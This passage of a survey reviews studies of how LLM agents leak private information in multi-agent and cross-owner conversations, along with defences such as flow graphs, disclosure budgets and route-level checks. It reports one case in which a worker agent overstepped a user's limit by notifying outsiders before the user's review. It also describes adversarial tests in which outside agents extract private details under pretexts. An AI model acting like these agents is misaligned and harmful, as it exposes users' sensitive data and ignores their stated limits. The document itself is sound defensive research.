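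*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) restores the missing parameters with a privacy flow graph, which represents a task as a series of transfers between the user, the agent, its tools and the final recipient. Each transfer is an edge with a value for each of the five parameters, and an LLM judge assesses each edge separately.

In their example, a user called Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. The assistant searches her calendar, contacts and email. It needs the manager's address and perhaps the times of the meetings she will miss, but the search also returns a fertility consultation and emails about IVF. If the message to the manager then mentions the IVF treatment, the disclosure can be traced through the graph to an overly broad query or to a tool that returned too much.

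The researchers tested seven OpenAI and Anthropic models on 62 scenarios about Emma. Depending on the model, the final output leaked information in 24% to 40% of scenarios, but 82% to 94% had a violation somewhere along the way. Most of these violations occurred when Emma gave the agent more detail than it needed or a tool returned more than the task required. Fewer arose in the agent's own queries or final messages.

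This breakdown is useful to developers because it suggests that a calendar tool should be able to return free times without event titles. As a count of privacy violations, however, it faces the same objection as AgentLeak. Emma's disclosure to her own assistant, and the assistant's reading of her own calendar, are violations only if the transmission principle for those flows is strict necessity. Many users would reject that rule because they want an assistant that knows about their lives.

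### When several people share the system

The objection is much weaker when agents in one system work for different people. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studies workplaces where a team shares a set of agents. In such a workplace, a message to a colleague's agent, or a note in a memory that agent can read, may give the colleague information they should not have.

PiSAs has 265 scenarios and 5,751 facts, and its nine kinds of task include scheduling meetings, assigning software work and deciding whether a patient can leave hospital. Each fact has one label for whether it is appropriate for the task and another for which users may see it. Both are needed because one does not determine the other. The supermarket's shift planner is allowed to know that the employee can work only four hours a day, and needs this for the rota. Her colleagues are not allowed to know it,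 although it is relevant to the rota they all share. A personnel officer is allowed to know about a warning on her file, but it has no place in a decision about her hours.

An appropriateness violation occurs when a fact that does not suit the task appears in the information gathered for the decision or in a message between agents. A visibility violation occurs when a fact reaches the agent or memory of a user who is not allowed to see it. No user or agent is malicious, and every task can be solved without violations.

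The researchers tested eight models, most of them released in 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. They used three setups: a single agent with access to everything, one agent per user with a coordinator that relays all messages, and one agent per user with direct messages between agents. All agents had a strict instruction to put privacy first. The table gives averages over the eight models.

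| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts used or passed on | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Peer to peer | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

The two violation rates are the shares of facts that leaked in at least one of three runs, so the rates for a single run would be lower. Gupta and colleagues assign the 100% in the first row rather than measuring it, because all users share one agent that holds everything.

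Separating the agents reduced both kinds of violation but also left them with less of the information they needed. Compared with the single agent, the peer-to-peer systems leaked about half as many inappropriate facts and gathered about 40% fewer appropriate ones, so much of the improvement comes from sharing less of everything. Claude Fable 5.1 was more selective. Its appropriateness violations fell by more than 70%, from 40.3% with a single agent to 11.4% in the peer-to-peer system, while the number of needed facts it gathered fell by about a third.

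Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and arrangement. A run fails if it has even one violation of either kind or if the system does not gather every fact it needs. The test is demanding because a scenario has about 22 facts on average, and some failures are omissions rather than leaks. All single-agent runs fail by definition. The best result came from GPT-6 Astra working peer to peer, where about one run in five gathered every needed fact without a violation.

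### How memory moves violations

Gupta and colleagues then gave the peer-to-peer agents memory, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the model. Each agent had private notes and could read and write a store shared by the whole team. With memory, the share of needed facts that the agents gathered rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on how strictly the instructions emphasised privacy. The share of inappropriate facts in their messages fell, from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest instruction.

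The messages improved partly because there were fewer of them. An agent that can look something up in the shared store doesn't need to ask a colleague's agent. But every other agent also reads whatever one agent writes there. The share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% without memory to 35.6–50.0% with it. An evaluator who monitored only the messages would have wrongly concluded that memory improved privacy.

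Without memory, for example, the shift planner's agent asks the personnel officer's agent for the employee's four-hour limit, and nobody else sees the answer. With memory, the personnel officer's agent may write the limit in the team's notes so that nobody has to ask again. The planner's agent finds it there, and so do the agents of everyone who works on the employee's shift.

In AgentLeak, memory added no leaking traces, which seems to contradict this, but the two benchmarks count different things. AgentLeak counts traces that contain any leak, and almost all of those already had one in their messages. PiSAs counts individual facts and the users who can reach them, so its count goes up when a fact reaches three more people through the memory.

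Memory in PiSAs lasts for only one run. In a real office, it would persist, and a note from one task could turn up in another months later. The 35.6% to 50.0% therefore does not include such leaks.

### Why relevant details leak most

PiSAs contains three kinds of inappropriate facts. Some are personal details unrelated to the task. Others are private details attached to something the agent needs, such as the medical appointment that makes a person unavailable at ten o'clock. The rest are distractors, which look relevant to the decision but are not part of the rules for making it. If the supermarket plans shifts by hours and qualifications, a remark that the employee looked tired before her leave would be a distractor.

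As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked 0.2% of the unrelated personal details, 35.7% of the attached private details and 42.9% of the distractors. The order was the same in systems with several agents, though the rates were generally lower.

The model apparently filters by topic. When it schedules a meeting, it can easily leave out someone's divorce, which is unrelated. But a medical appointment at ten o'clock explains why the person cannot attend, so it seems relevant. The agent would have to notice that only the time is necessary and write "unavailable from ten to eleven" instead. When the researchers supplied such a version and marked the private details as private, violations fell substantially. They point out that this is not a usable defence, because someone would have to make the judgement for the agent in advance.

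The rates of 35.7% and 42.9% probably include some disclosures that many people would accept. Human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the benchmark's labels for whether a fact was appropriate to share. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, the annotators accepted a fact that the benchmark labeled inappropriate. Most of these facts were either private details attached to useful ones or weak evidence, which were also the kinds that leaked most. However, the annotators' leniency is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two rates and 0.2%.

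### The shape of the network

How information spreads also depends on which agents can communicate. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six arrangements of four to six agents, including a chain, a tree, a star with a central hub and a complete network linking every pair. One agent received a private document, such as an adoption certificate. Another was instructed to seek information on the pretext that the group's task required it. All agents then worked on a harmless question about the subject for up to ten rounds, and the researchers measured the share of private items that the seeker recovered.

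With four agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, the seeker recovered 29.65% of the items in a complete network and 17.47% in a tree. Distance from the agent with the document mattered more than the network's overall shape. In a chain of six agents, the rate was 21.80% when the seeker was next to that agent, 6.41% when it was three steps away and 1.28% at the far end. Most leaks occurred in the first two or three rounds. Dates and places leaked far more readily than names or official identity numbers, which suggests that the models withheld what looked like an identifier but disclosed the surrounding details.

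The choice of model had a larger effect than the shape of the network. With GPT-4o, the rates were between about 1% and 5% for every shape, and the differences between shapes were small and less consistent. The study also includes an agent that tries to obtain information, so its rates do not measure accidental oversharing among cooperative agents.

Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical networks. In PiSAs, however, peer-to-peer agents, which could all contact one another and so formed a complete network, had fewer appropriateness violations than agents that communicated through a coordinator. This is probably because agents in the two studies use their connections differently. In *Topology Matters*, each agent sees what all its neighbours write in every round, so every additional connection carries more text. In PiSAs, an agent chooses one colleague to message at a time, and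 the others do not see the message. For the supermarket, whether the personnel officer's agent answers only the agent that asked may therefore matter more than how many agents it can reach.

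## Disclosures that become inappropriate over several steps

A message can be appropriate when an agent sends it and still contribute to a violation. In a cumulative disclosure, a transfer becomes inappropriate because of what the recipient already holds. In a transitive disclosure, an initially appropriate transfer leads to the information reaching another recipient who should not have it. Wu and colleagues use these terms to distinguish both from direct disclosure, where the transfer itself is wrong. Checking one message at a time tends to miss cumulative and transitive disclosures because detecting them depends on what the recipient received earlier or will do next.

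### How harmless facts add up

Suppose the supermarket's manager knows only that the employee was away for ten weeks, and puts the chance that she had cancer at 5%. Over the next fortnight, the rota agent receives three requests, each reasonable for planning shifts:

- She cannot work on three Thursday mornings, two weeks apart.
- She should stay off the fish counter for now.
- She should work in the stockroom instead of on the tills while colds are going round.

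A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a fact supports a conclusion. A ratio of 3 means that the fact is three times as likely if she had cancer as if she did not. In this example, the three facts have invented ratios of 3, 4 and 5. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio. A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19.

| What the manager has learned | Odds of cancer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
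| Only the absence | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The Thursday mornings | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| The fish counter | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| The stockroom | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| All three, if independent | 60 to 19 | 76% |

Anyone who checked a single request would conclude that cancer remained unlikely. The effect of a request also depends on when it arrives. The request about Thursday mornings raises the probability of cancer from 5% to 14% if it comes first, and from 51% to 76% if it comes last.

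The calculation of 76% depends on the facts being independent, both among people who had cancer and among people who did not. This is doubtful, since someone taking drugs for another illness might also need to avoid strong smells and crowds. If the stockroom request gave no further evidence of cancer once the manager knew about the fish counter, the odds of cancer would be 12 to 19, a probability of 39%.

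Facts that depend on each other can also reveal more together than separately. Suppose one agent sends a large random number and another sends the employee's salary plus that number. Neither number is useful alone, but subtracting the first from the second gives her exact salary. So limiting what each message reveals by itself does not guarantee a limit on what the messages reveal together.

### Secrets split between agents

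Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether agents could prevent such combinations. In one scenario, one agent holds the name for each customer number, another holds the medical purchases made under each number, and a third holds insurance claims. A questioner who combines their answers learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. The questioner can then infer that John is probably worried about his heart, which no agent's table records.

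The 119 scenarios include sensitive conclusions like this one and benign ones that require combining information in the same way. In each scenario, the questioner receives a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask them, so the results approximate the most a questioner could learn. They don't measure how often a real questioner would succeed.

Patil and colleagues compared plain step-by-step reasoning with two defences. In the theory-of-mind defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and refuses if its answer would complete a sensitive inference. In the consensus defence, the agents pool their records of questions and answers, then vote on each reply. They refuse if any agent votes against it.

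The table gives the share of sensitive scenarios where the questioner failed to reach the conclusion, followed by the share of benign scenarios where it succeeded.

| Model answering the questions | Plain reasoning | Theory of mind | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

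Theory of mind reduced benign success by 2 to 13 percentage points. The consensus defence did not reduce it compared with plain reasoning, but it required every agent to tell the others what it had been asked and how it had answered. This creates a new information flow that a clinic, an insurer and a supermarket could hardly justify.

Both defences also relied on a list of the combinations that counted as sensitive. When agents had only this list and their own past questions, Qwen3-32B blocked 29.8% of sensitive scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.1%, and GPT-5 92.1%. The two weaker models mostly failed to use the earlier questions. All three models are now old, so current ones may need less help.

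Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, found much less evidence of accumulation. In 485 scenarios from AgentLeak, they looked for withheld facts that someone could reconstruct from content that did not state them. Their 179,098 checks covered single channels, pairs of channels and pairs of agents' views. A judge model flagged 550 possible reconstructions, and the researchers rejected all of them after manual checks. In runs of 20 turns, two-thirds of the first disclosures happened by the third turn. *AgentCIScope* (2026) likewise reports that for most set-ups, average leakage differed by less than 5% between the shortest and longest fifths of agents' runs.

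The two studies differ mainly in their material. Patil and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the fragments fit together, and they told the questioner where to find them. AgentLeak's scenarios were not built this way, and many of their protected facts, such as account numbers, are impossible to guess from hints, while an illness is much easier to guess. *InferPriv* (2026) tested whether a curious recipient could deduce personal attributes from an assistant's reply. Substantially more information leaked through inference than through direct disclosure. Instructions to protect privacy reduced leakage by inference but did not eliminate it.

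An agent can also combine the information itself. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests agents that can draw a sensitive conclusion from the results of several tools. The average leakage rate across eight models was 90.24%, and a defence based on privacy principles reduced it to 46.58%.

### Budgets for what a recipient may learn

One response is to keep a running total of what each disclosure reveals and stop when the total gets too high. Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, built a program for this that runs on the user's own machine. Before a message leaves, a local model marks its sensitive parts and proposes to keep, generalise, replace or remove each one. A separate program without a language model then works out the cost of the release in bits and adds it to the total. It authorises the release only if

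Σ costᵢ ≤ *B*

where *B* is the budget for the whole task. Each bit doubles the probability that an observer's best guess about the secret is right. The program charges more for recipients it trusts less, and it charges the highest rate for anything the local model fails to label.

The arithmetic guarantees that the total estimated leakage never exceeds the budget, even if someone tricks the local model, but the estimates may not match what a real observer could infer. Xie and Li made the estimates with two language models and tested them against two stronger ones. The true leakage stayed within the estimate for 92.1% of releases, slightly below the target of 95%.

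On 500 multi-step tasks, OCELOT leaked 0.31 bits on average and completed 91.3% of tasks. Two filters that checked each message separately leaked 1.97 and 2.13 bits. When four recipients pooled what they had received, they identified the secret in 6.8% of cases with OCELOT and in 57.2% and 61.3% with the filters. OCELOT added 18.3% to the running time.

Choosing the budget is harder than enforcing it. Xie and Li compare systems against a budget of four bits, which allows the observer's best guess to become up to 16 times as likely to be right. If the manager had started with 20 equally likely explanations for the employee's absence, each at 5%, raising one of them to 76% would have used only 3.9 bits, so a budget for her diagnosis would have to be much smaller.

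Simpler budgets assign a fixed weight to each kind of information. *PlanTwin* (2026) adds up the weights of the fields disclosed about an object and blocks any release that would take the sum over a threshold. It presents this as a practical rule, not a full information-theoretic guarantee. A plain sum ignores the extra risk of disclosing particular fields together.

Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, accounts for combinations by increasing every weight when another type of information appears in the conversation:

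score = Σ *w*(*v*) × (1 + 0.3 × number of other types present)

A name has a weight of 0.60, a location 0.50 and a medical condition 0.85. The name alone scores 0.60. The name and location together score 1.43, and all three score 3.12, more than their plain sum of 1.95. Once the score reaches a threshold of 2.0, CAMP replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones before sending it to an outside model. It then restores the real details in the model's reply.

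Panjwani tested CAMP on four invented conversations. A filter that examined each message separately let through three to six types of personal information, while Panjwani reports that CAMP let through none. However, CAMP forwards most messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold, which happened between turns 2 and 5. By then the outside provider had received any details in the earlier messages, and rewriting the history could not remove them from the provider's records.

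### How one fact travels too far

A budget for each recipient does not help if a recipient is entitled to a fact and then passes it on. In the return-to-work example, the insurer's claims agent may hold the diagnosis in confidence and may confirm the return date to the supermarket's rota agent. The trouble starts when it answers from the claim file:

| Step | Transfer | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
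| 1 | The records agent sends the claims agent the diagnosis. | Yes |
| 2 | The rota agent asks the claims agent to confirm the return date. | Yes |
| 3 | The claims agent replies, "Lymphoma claim: return confirmed for 11 January." | The date is, but the diagnosis is not |

A check at step 1 would find nothing wrong, and the clinic has no part in step 3. A check at step 3 could catch the disclosure, but only if the insurer's system still has a record that the diagnosis was shared in confidence. If the file contains only the word "lymphoma", the rota agent's request looks like a customer's question about its own policy, since the supermarket pays for the policy.

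Agents can fail to pass on a condition even within one system. In an example from *MasDrift* (2026), a user asked for an audit of a customer support queue and wanted to review the findings before anyone notified outsiders. The lead agent passed this limit to a supervising agent, but the supervising agent left it out when instructing a worker. The worker sent three notices to an external compliance office. Two of them included findings about which customers had sensitive data in the queue and what kinds.

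Agents that are not told the conditions for sharing information rarely ask about them. *EAIR* (2026) ran ten models through 90 episodes in which the handoff left out what the requester was authorised to receive. The agents could ask questions but did so in only six episodes, always about business details and never about who the requester was or which fields that person could have. The researchers had deliberately made the set-up vulnerable, for instance by encouraging agents to trust their colleagues. The result therefore shows that the agents did little to make up for missing conditions, but not how often conditions go missing in practice.

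Ogundoyin and Ikram measured separately whether protected facts leaked and how far they spread. They ran the same scenarios with the two original agents and then with larger groups. In every arrangement, 60.6% to 62.8% of scenarios had at least one leak. But a protected fact reached an added agent in 34.4% to 38.6% of scenarios with a coordinator and six workers, and in 49.9% to 52.2% with a two-level hierarchy of seven agents. A test that recorded only whether a leak occurred would have shown almost no difference between these arrangements.

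The number of agents mattered less than their arrangement. When agents worked peer to peer without an attack, a protected fact reached an added agent in 45.6% of scenarios with four agents and 44.7% with ten. The added agents had no permission to see any protected fact, so these rates, like AgentLeak's, measure how information spreads inside a system.

### A limit for agents in a line

If each agent in a line reveals only a little, it would be useful to know how much the last one can reveal. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive a limit. Agent *i* holds a secret *Sᵢ*, receives the previous agent's output and produces its own output *Oᵢ*. The mutual information *I*(*Oᵢ*; *Sᵢ*) measures how much, on average, the output reveals about the secret. If this is at most *εᵢ* for each of *N* agents, then

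*I*(*O*_N; *S*₁, …, *S*_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) *εᵢ*

The left side is how much the final output reveals about all the secrets together. If five agents each leak at most 0.1 bits, the limit is 3.1 bits, because the weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 add up to 31. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage grows exponentially along the line and that leaks by early agents matter most.

The theorem is correct, but the doubling is a product of the proof. It assumes that the secrets are independent of one another and that each agent influences later ones only through its output. Under the same assumptions, a shorter argument gives a much lower limit. First separate the last agent's secret from the others:

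*I*(*O*_N; *S*₁, …, *S*_N) = *I*(*O*_N; *S*_N) + *I*(*O*_N; *S*₁, …, *S*_N−1 | *S*_N)

The first term on the right is at most *ε*_N. The other term cannot exceed what the previous agent's output revealed about the earlier secrets, because the last agent has no other source of information about them. Repeating this step for each earlier agent gives a limit of Σ *εᵢ*, in which an early leak counts no more than a late one. For the five agents, the limit is 0.5 bits.

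Asif and Amiri's experiments do not demonstrate exponential growth either. For one model answering medical questions, the measured leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. This measure averages what each agent's output revealed about that agent's own secret, whereas the theorem concerns what the final output reveals about all the agents' secrets.

Neither limit would protect the returning employee. The clinic, the insurer and her assistant all hold her diagnosis, so their secrets are not independent. The manager also sees messages from more than one agent, and two messages can together reveal a secret that neither reveals alone, as in the example of the salary and the random number.

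### Judging the whole route

Wu and colleagues take a different approach, called Task-Graph Contextual Integrity (TG-CI), which judges an item's whole planned route before releasing it. The method uses three records:

- The **task graph** shows which agents take part, what each has to do and which transfers the task requires. Each transfer is an arrow, or edge, with its own transmission rule. Two agents that could contact each other have no edge between them unless the plan calls for a transfer.
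- The **disclosure history**, *D*(*v*), records what recipient *v* has already received through the channels that the system monitors.
- The **propagation scope**, *P*, is the part of the graph through which a particular item would travel, starting from its source.

For each edge from a sender *u* to a recipient *v*, a language model acting as judge considers the five parameters of contextual integrity together with the recipient's history. The item may travel through its scope only if every edge passes:

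TGCI = ⋀ CI(⟨subject, *u*, *v*, information type, transmission principle⟩ | *D*(*v*)), for every edge (*u*, *v*) in *P*

The symbol ⋀ means "and", so one forbidden transfer makes the whole flow inappropriate. The history covers cumulative disclosure, because it shows the judge that the rota agent has already received the information about the Thursday mornings and the fish counter when the request for stockroom work arrives. The scope covers transitive disclosure, because it includes every transfer on the route. The clinic may send the diagnosis to the insurer, but the insurer may not pass it to the supermarket, so the whole route is inappropriate.

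TG-CI can respond to a failed route in two ways. Full-Scope mode blocks the item at its source, so the diagnosis never leaves the clinic. This keeps it from the supermarket, but the insurer needs it to assess the claim. Auto-Region mode lets the item travel until the first edge the judge forbids and removes it there. The claims agent receives the diagnosis, and a filter on its messages to the rota agent deletes any sentence that reveals the diagnosis but lets the return date through. If the filter cannot separate the two, it blocks the message. It also blocks messages to any agent to which the graph has no edge.

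The system adds an item to a recipient's history as soon as it authorises the transfer, even if the item never arrives. This is cautious only if a recipient's prior knowledge never makes a further disclosure more acceptable, but sometimes it does. For example, a nurse may discuss a patient's illness with the patient's husband if the patient has already told him about it. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by instructing the judge that history cannot authorise a flow, so TG-CI cannot represent norms like the one in this example.

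### The MAPLE-Bench test

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MAPLE-Bench, a set of 144 cases from health care, finance, personnel management and everyday life. Each case has four agents, at least one of them compromised, and a final recipient. The agents share 30 pieces of information but need only seven of them to answer five multiple-choice questions. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the agents and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge.

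| Method | What it checks | Mean unauthorised disclosures per case | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 15.84 | 80.97% |
| Local-History CI | Each release from memory, with the recipient's history | 10.47 | 83.26% |
| Online Atomic CI | Every transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.69% |
| TG-CI, Auto-Region | The planned route, removing items at the first forbidden edge | 1.49 | 80.00% |
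| TG-CI, Full-Scope | The planned route, blocking items at the source | 0.62 | 77.92% |

The counts include repeated deliveries of the same item. Transitive disclosures were the largest group without protection, and they accounted for most of TG-CI's advantage over the simpler checks.

Online Atomic CI should in principle stop every transitive disclosure, because it examines the forbidden transfer when it happens. Its 6.11 remaining disclosures probably result from mistakes by the judge, which has to recognise protected facts in messages that agents have reworded. TG-CI judges each item before any agent rephrases it.

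This protection requires a lot of computation. The judge used an average of 133,100 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) in Auto-Region mode and 144,500 in Full-Scope mode, more than with either simpler check. Full-Scope used more because agents that did not get an item asked for more information. Accuracy also depended on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the judging, accuracy fell from 81.04% without protection to 68.40% in Auto-Region mode and 62.22% in Full-Scope mode.

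The test of cumulative disclosure is fairly narrow. Each case lists two pairs of facts that together reveal something sensitive. The employee's three requests form a looser pattern, in which each fact makes cancer somewhat more likely but no two of them confirm it. A judge that does well on the listed pairs might still miss this looser pattern.

### When no one sees the whole graph

TG-CI assumes that the task graph stays fixed while the agents work, but real agents change their plans. If the clinic's records agent does not reply, the employee's assistant might ask the insurer for the document instead, which adds an edge to the graph that nobody has judged for appropriateness. Wu and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

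The method also assumes that one system handles every memory request and every message. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but the four agents in the return-to-work example each have a different owner. The clinic may not know that the claims agent confirms return dates to employers, so its graph may lack the edge that makes the diagnosis risky to share. Even if the clinic knew, only the insurer could put a filter on that edge.

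Nobody has the rota agent's full disclosure history either. The employee's assistant has a record of what it sent, and the insurer has a record of what it confirmed, but neither record includes what the manager heard in the canteen. OCELOT has the same gap, because its ledger covers only what leaves the user's own system. The four owners could report every disclosure to a shared register, but the register would show who knows what about the employee's illness, which the supermarket should not see.

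Another option is to attach the conditions to the information. *MNC* (2026) proposes disclosure contracts that limit both what a message may contain and what the recipient may do with it. Within one application, the developer or a policy authority can issue these contracts and have the software enforce them. The clinic could send the diagnosis with a similar condition, "only to assess this claim", but it would still have to rely on the insurer's software to enforce it.

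## What agents reveal when they talk to other people's agents

When agents with different owners have no shared software to enforce conditions on information, each agent has to decide during the conversation what to tell the other. Whatever the employee's assistant writes to the rota agent reaches her employer, so the information has clearly gone to someone else. That was doubtful for messages inside a single system.

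Deciding what to share is harder in a conversation with another person's agent than in a single email. The two owners may want different things, so a fact that helps one can cost the other money. An agent can rarely say nothing, because people cannot agree on a shift or a price without revealing something about their circumstances. Requests arrive over many turns, and each can build on the last answer. The other agent's behavior also suggests what is normal to share.

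### A conversation about one shift

Suppose the supermarket expects a delivery at eight in the morning on Thursday 4 February, and the rota agent asks whether the employee can check it in. Her assistant appropriately replies that she cannot work before one o'clock that day. The rota agent asks whether she could move her other commitment, and the assistant says no. So far the employer has learned only when she is available.

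The rota agent then explains that two colleagues also want the morning off. One of them has a hospital visit, and medical reasons take priority. The assistant has a good reason to reply that the employee's appointment is medical too, since this would probably get her the morning off. The rota agent asks how long this will go on, so that it can plan ahead. The assistant answers, "Every second Thursday until her treatment ends," which is probably enough for her manager to guess what the treatment is for.

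The rota agent has not deceived anyone. Its questions are reasonable for filling a shift, and its remark about the colleague, which was itself inappropriate, makes a medical explanation seem expected. But the employer is still entitled to learn only the hours when she cannot work. The assistant could have answered, "She is unavailable on the mornings of 4 and 18 February but can work from one o'clock on both days." If the store does give priority to medical reasons, the assistant could ask her whether she wants to tell the personnel officer.

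### Outside agents that ask for too much

Some agents try to obtain information they should not have. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests conversations between a user's assistant and an outside company's agent. The assistant has to plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance, and it can read the user's mail, medical history and financial records. The company's agent has information on the available hotels, houses or policies, and it tries to obtain a particular private detail by giving a reason that sounds relevant to the task. The benchmark has 12 invented users and 611 of these attempts, plus 253 attempts to induce the assistant to take harmful actions or make unwanted purchases.

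The researchers sorted the private details by how closely they relate to the task. The table shows the share of attempts in which Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed each kind.

| Kind of detail | Example from a house purchase | Insurance | House purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, but only in a general form | Whose parents visit, how often and from where, when "needs a guest room" would do | 94% | 91% |
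| Related to the task but private | When the couple plan to have children | 83% | 78% |
| Unrelated | A father's job title and employer | 58% | 72% |

The assistant was most likely to disclose details about subjects it had to discuss anyway. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed health information in 96% of attempts when the task was to choose insurance and in 50% when it was to buy a house. Blocking whole subjects would not solve this, because the outside agent needs some information about them, such as the buyers' wish for a guest room.

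Across all three kinds of task, GPT-5 disclosed the detail in 85% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 in 73% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 38%. On travel tasks alone, the rates for seven models ranged from 28% to 89%. (The range of 37% to 88% in the paper's summary leaves out two lower travel results.) All the models date from 2025 or earlier. In these tests, the other agent was trying to extract information and the assistants could not check its claims against a trusted source, so the rates do not measure how often an honest hotel's agent would end up with a guest's medical history.

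### What negotiators give away

In a negotiation, private information often explains why someone holds a position. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 negotiations built around such information. In each, three to seven agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal. No agent is malicious, but their preferences conflict, and each holds facts that would hurt its owner if revealed.

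In one case, four parties negotiated over bringing renewable power into an electricity grid. A public official knew, under a confidentiality agreement, that a planned data centre would raise demand, so the official's agent pushed for a quick deal with more capacity. When the head of the utility argued for a slower timetable, the agent had to justify the hurry. Its real reason was confidential, but it hinted at a huge new project.

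Juneja and colleagues ran the negotiations with and without telling the agents which facts they must not disclose. An LLM judge then decided whether a reader of the conversation could infer each private fact. The table shows the share of private facts that leaked, and how often the agents reached agreement when nobody had told them what was private.

| Model | Leaked without the instruction | Leaked with the instruction | Agreement reached without the instruction |
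|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 13.5% |

The paper's abstract wrongly gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with the instruction. Most leaks were hints, and agents stated only 5% to 13% of the private facts outright. The instruction reduced leaks by 4 to 10 percentage points, so not knowing what was private explains only a small part of the problem.

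MAGPIE protects whatever an owner would prefer to hide, even if flow norms don't protect it. Juneja and colleagues illustrate their scoring with a chairman who supports a project because he expects a personal donation in return. Their judge would count it as a leak if this motive became clear. But the norms of public office usually require people to declare such an interest, so hiding it would be inappropriate.

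The owner's limit, the worst terms the owner would accept, is the clearest example of something a negotiator should keep secret. Suppose the employee would rather not work on Saturdays but would accept two a month. If her assistant tells the rota agent this limit at the start, the rota agent has no reason to propose fewer than two.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how much an agent loses by disclosing its owner's limit. The benchmark has 1,764 scenarios in which an agent negotiates for a person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. A fixed program makes the other side's offers. If the agent states its owner's limit, the program offers exactly that and stays there. A simple rule-based agent obtained 70% of the possible gain on average, but this fell to zero when Liu added a sentence stating the limit to its messages. The same sentence reduced the gain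 for two language models by about 30 percentage points, counting only cases where they reached agreement both with and without it and had not already disclosed the limit themselves. These are worst-case losses, because many current language models fail to exploit a limit even when they know it.

The 17 open-weight models that Liu tested stated their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one billing dispute, an agent asked for a credit of $165, added that its client needed at least $145, and got $145. Agents mostly volunteered the limit, perhaps because giving a reason is a normal way to support a request. They stated it only about one percentage point more often when the other side probed for it or for other private facts than when the other side was cooperative.

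### The sender, the receiver and the length of the conversation

*Loose Lips* examines how disclosure varies with the model each agent uses and the length of their conversation. One agent contacts another for a purpose such as applying for a loan or consulting a psychiatrist. Each agent has the memories of a different invented person, which contain 147 personal facts on average. Pairing ten of these people in every order across 49 tasks produces 4,410 conversations for each set-up. The researchers used GPT-5 to label which of the sender's facts suited each task, then counted those that the sender stated in full.

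The next table shows results for six-turn conversations, averaged over five receiving models and three sets of instructions. "With reasoning" means the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

| Sending model | Private facts disclosed | Needed facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 4.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 2.2% | 33.0% |
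| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.5% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 25.7% |

These rates are far lower than those in CONVERSE and MAGPIE, mainly because they use a different denominator. Most of a person's 147 facts are irrelevant to a given task and would never come up. With a hundred private facts, a rate of 4% still means four inappropriate disclosures in one conversation.

Leakage depended heavily on the sender's model but hardly at all on the receiver's, averaging between 2.3% and 2.6% for every receiver model. In these cooperative conversations, leaks depended mostly on what the sender chose to say and little on how skilfully the receiver asked. Reasoning raised leakage by only 0.4 percentage points in both pairs of models, and the reasoning models also shared more of the facts the task needed.

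Leakage increased with conversation length for some models but not others. For Qwen3 4B with reasoning and no privacy instruction, it rose from about 1.6% after one turn to 4.9% after six, which is the basis for the paper's statement that leakage rises up to threefold. It rose by 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and did not rise for Qwen3 8B with reasoning. The paper's table of these results prints the percentages ten times too large. Within the six-turn conversations, almost every model leaked most in the first two turns and less in each later turn. An assistant is therefore most likely to reveal too much when it introduces its request, before the other agent has had much chance to draw information out of it.

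*Loose Lips* reports that an instruction to follow contextual integrity reduced leakage by 61% on average, but the effect varied widely. In the comparison of conversation lengths, the instruction reduced leakage in six-turn conversations by 43% for Qwen3 4B with reasoning and by 16% for Qwen3 8B with reasoning. Leakage rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, which leaked little even without the instruction.

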